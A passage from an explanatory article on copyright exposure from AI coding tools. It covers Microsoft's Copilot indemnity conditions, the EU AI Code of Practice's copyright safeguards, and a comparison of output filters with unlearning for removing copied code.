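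### How indemnities depend on the filter

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft defends business customers against certain intellectual property claims over the output of its AI products, including Copilot. To qualify, a Copilot customer must either set the filter to Block or comply with the licenses that Copilot cites, according to Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations*. The rule took effect on 1 November 2023.

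Microsoft also will not defend a customer who disabled or evaded a product's safety systems, lacked the rights to the material in the prompt, or used the output in a way the customer knew or should have known was likely to infringe. Salva describes GitHub's own indemnity as covering unmodified suggestions, which excludes much of the code programmers ship. Those terms may have changed, because GitHub's *Customer Terms* put customers who have bought directly from GitHub since 5 March 2026 under a new agreement.

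Agents complicate these conditions. A company could set the filter to Block, as Microsoft requires, and still receive matching code from the cloud agent. If the session log links to a GPL file and the company ships the code without reading the log, Microsoft could argue that the company should have known of the problem. Spark doesn't cite licenses, so a company using it has no cited license to comply with. It is unclear how Microsoft would treat either case.

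For Microsoft to cover them, developers who build on Azure's OpenAI models must switch on the code-matching filter, test their product for copied output, and keep a report of the results. If the filter runs after the user has received the text, Microsoft covers flagged code only if the customer complies with the code's license.

An indemnity changes who pays for a claim but gives nothing to the programmer whose code the model copied. Coverage depends on whether the output matches existing code, not on whether it contains protected expression. Customers therefore have a reason to avoid FizzBuzz from a GPL repository but no similar reason to avoid a renamed copy of the courier module, which Copilot may not flag.

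### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. In its copyright chapter, signatories commit to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" that prevent their models from reproducing protected training content "in an infringing manner". They must also prohibit infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, warn users against them in the documentation.

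The Code calls for safeguards against reproduction "in an infringing manner," so it doesn't require anyone to block FizzBuzz, which a model can reproduce without infringing. A model that reproduces the courier module's structure under new names may infringe, so an exact-match filter might not be enough. The Code leaves the choice of safeguard open and sets no match length. A March 2025 draft would have had signatories limit memorization that repeatedly led to infringing outputs. The final text doesn't mention memorization, which makes it easier to argue that a filter is sufficient. However, the Code does not replace copyright law, and the Munich court treated memorization itself as an infringement.

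The measure applies whether a company uses its model in its own products or supplies it to others. Signatories must also name a contact for copyright owners and handle sufficiently precise complaints within a reasonable time. This gives a programmer like Tim Davis a formal way to complain, but no right to a particular remedy.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying duties on 2 August 2026. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not appear to have published a test for whether a safeguard against copied code is adequate.

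### Filters compared with unlearning

| | Output filter | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a new complaint | Adding a file to the index | A training run and new tests for copying and lost skills |
| Continuing cost | A search for every output | Repeating the tests, and perhaps the training, after each update |
| Correcting a mistake | Deleting the entry | Restoring older weights or training the model again |
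| Memorized text in the weights | Unchanged | Harder to extract, but possibly still there |
| Published weights | No protection unless the person running the model adds a filter | Included in the weights, though further training may undo it |

For a company that already has an output filter, blocking a file takes less work than unlearning it. Copilot needs the index anyway, so adding one more file to a blocklist takes almost no extra work. Each round of unlearning also risks damaging the model's other abilities, while a filter's mistakes affect only the outputs it blocks.

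A filter is easy to reverse, so it suits the parts of a file on which courts disagree. The developer could block the courier module's 140 tokens of interface signatures now and unblock them if a court holds that copyright doesn't protect them. If the developer had instead trained the model to forget the signatures, it would have to undo that training, along with any other changes made in the same run.

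A developer can also build a filter for a particular complaint, which avoids many of the problems with Copilot's general rule. For the courier module, the filter could list only the 300 protected tokens, use a shorter matching window for the distinctive names and comments, and compare the structure after replacing names with placeholders. False matches would be less of a problem because the filter would look for one file's protected expression, not for any text in billions of files. A lawyer would first have to separate the protected parts of the file from the rest, as for unlearning.

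Filters give little protection once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can run the model without the filter. The developer also can't update a filter on someone else's computer when a new complaint arrives. Hugging Face's extension lets users of open models check for copied code, but they have to choose to use it. Before releasing a new open-weight model, the developer can keep disputed files out of the training data or make the model unlearn them. Neither an updated filter nor a newly unlearned version will change the copies that people have already downloaded.
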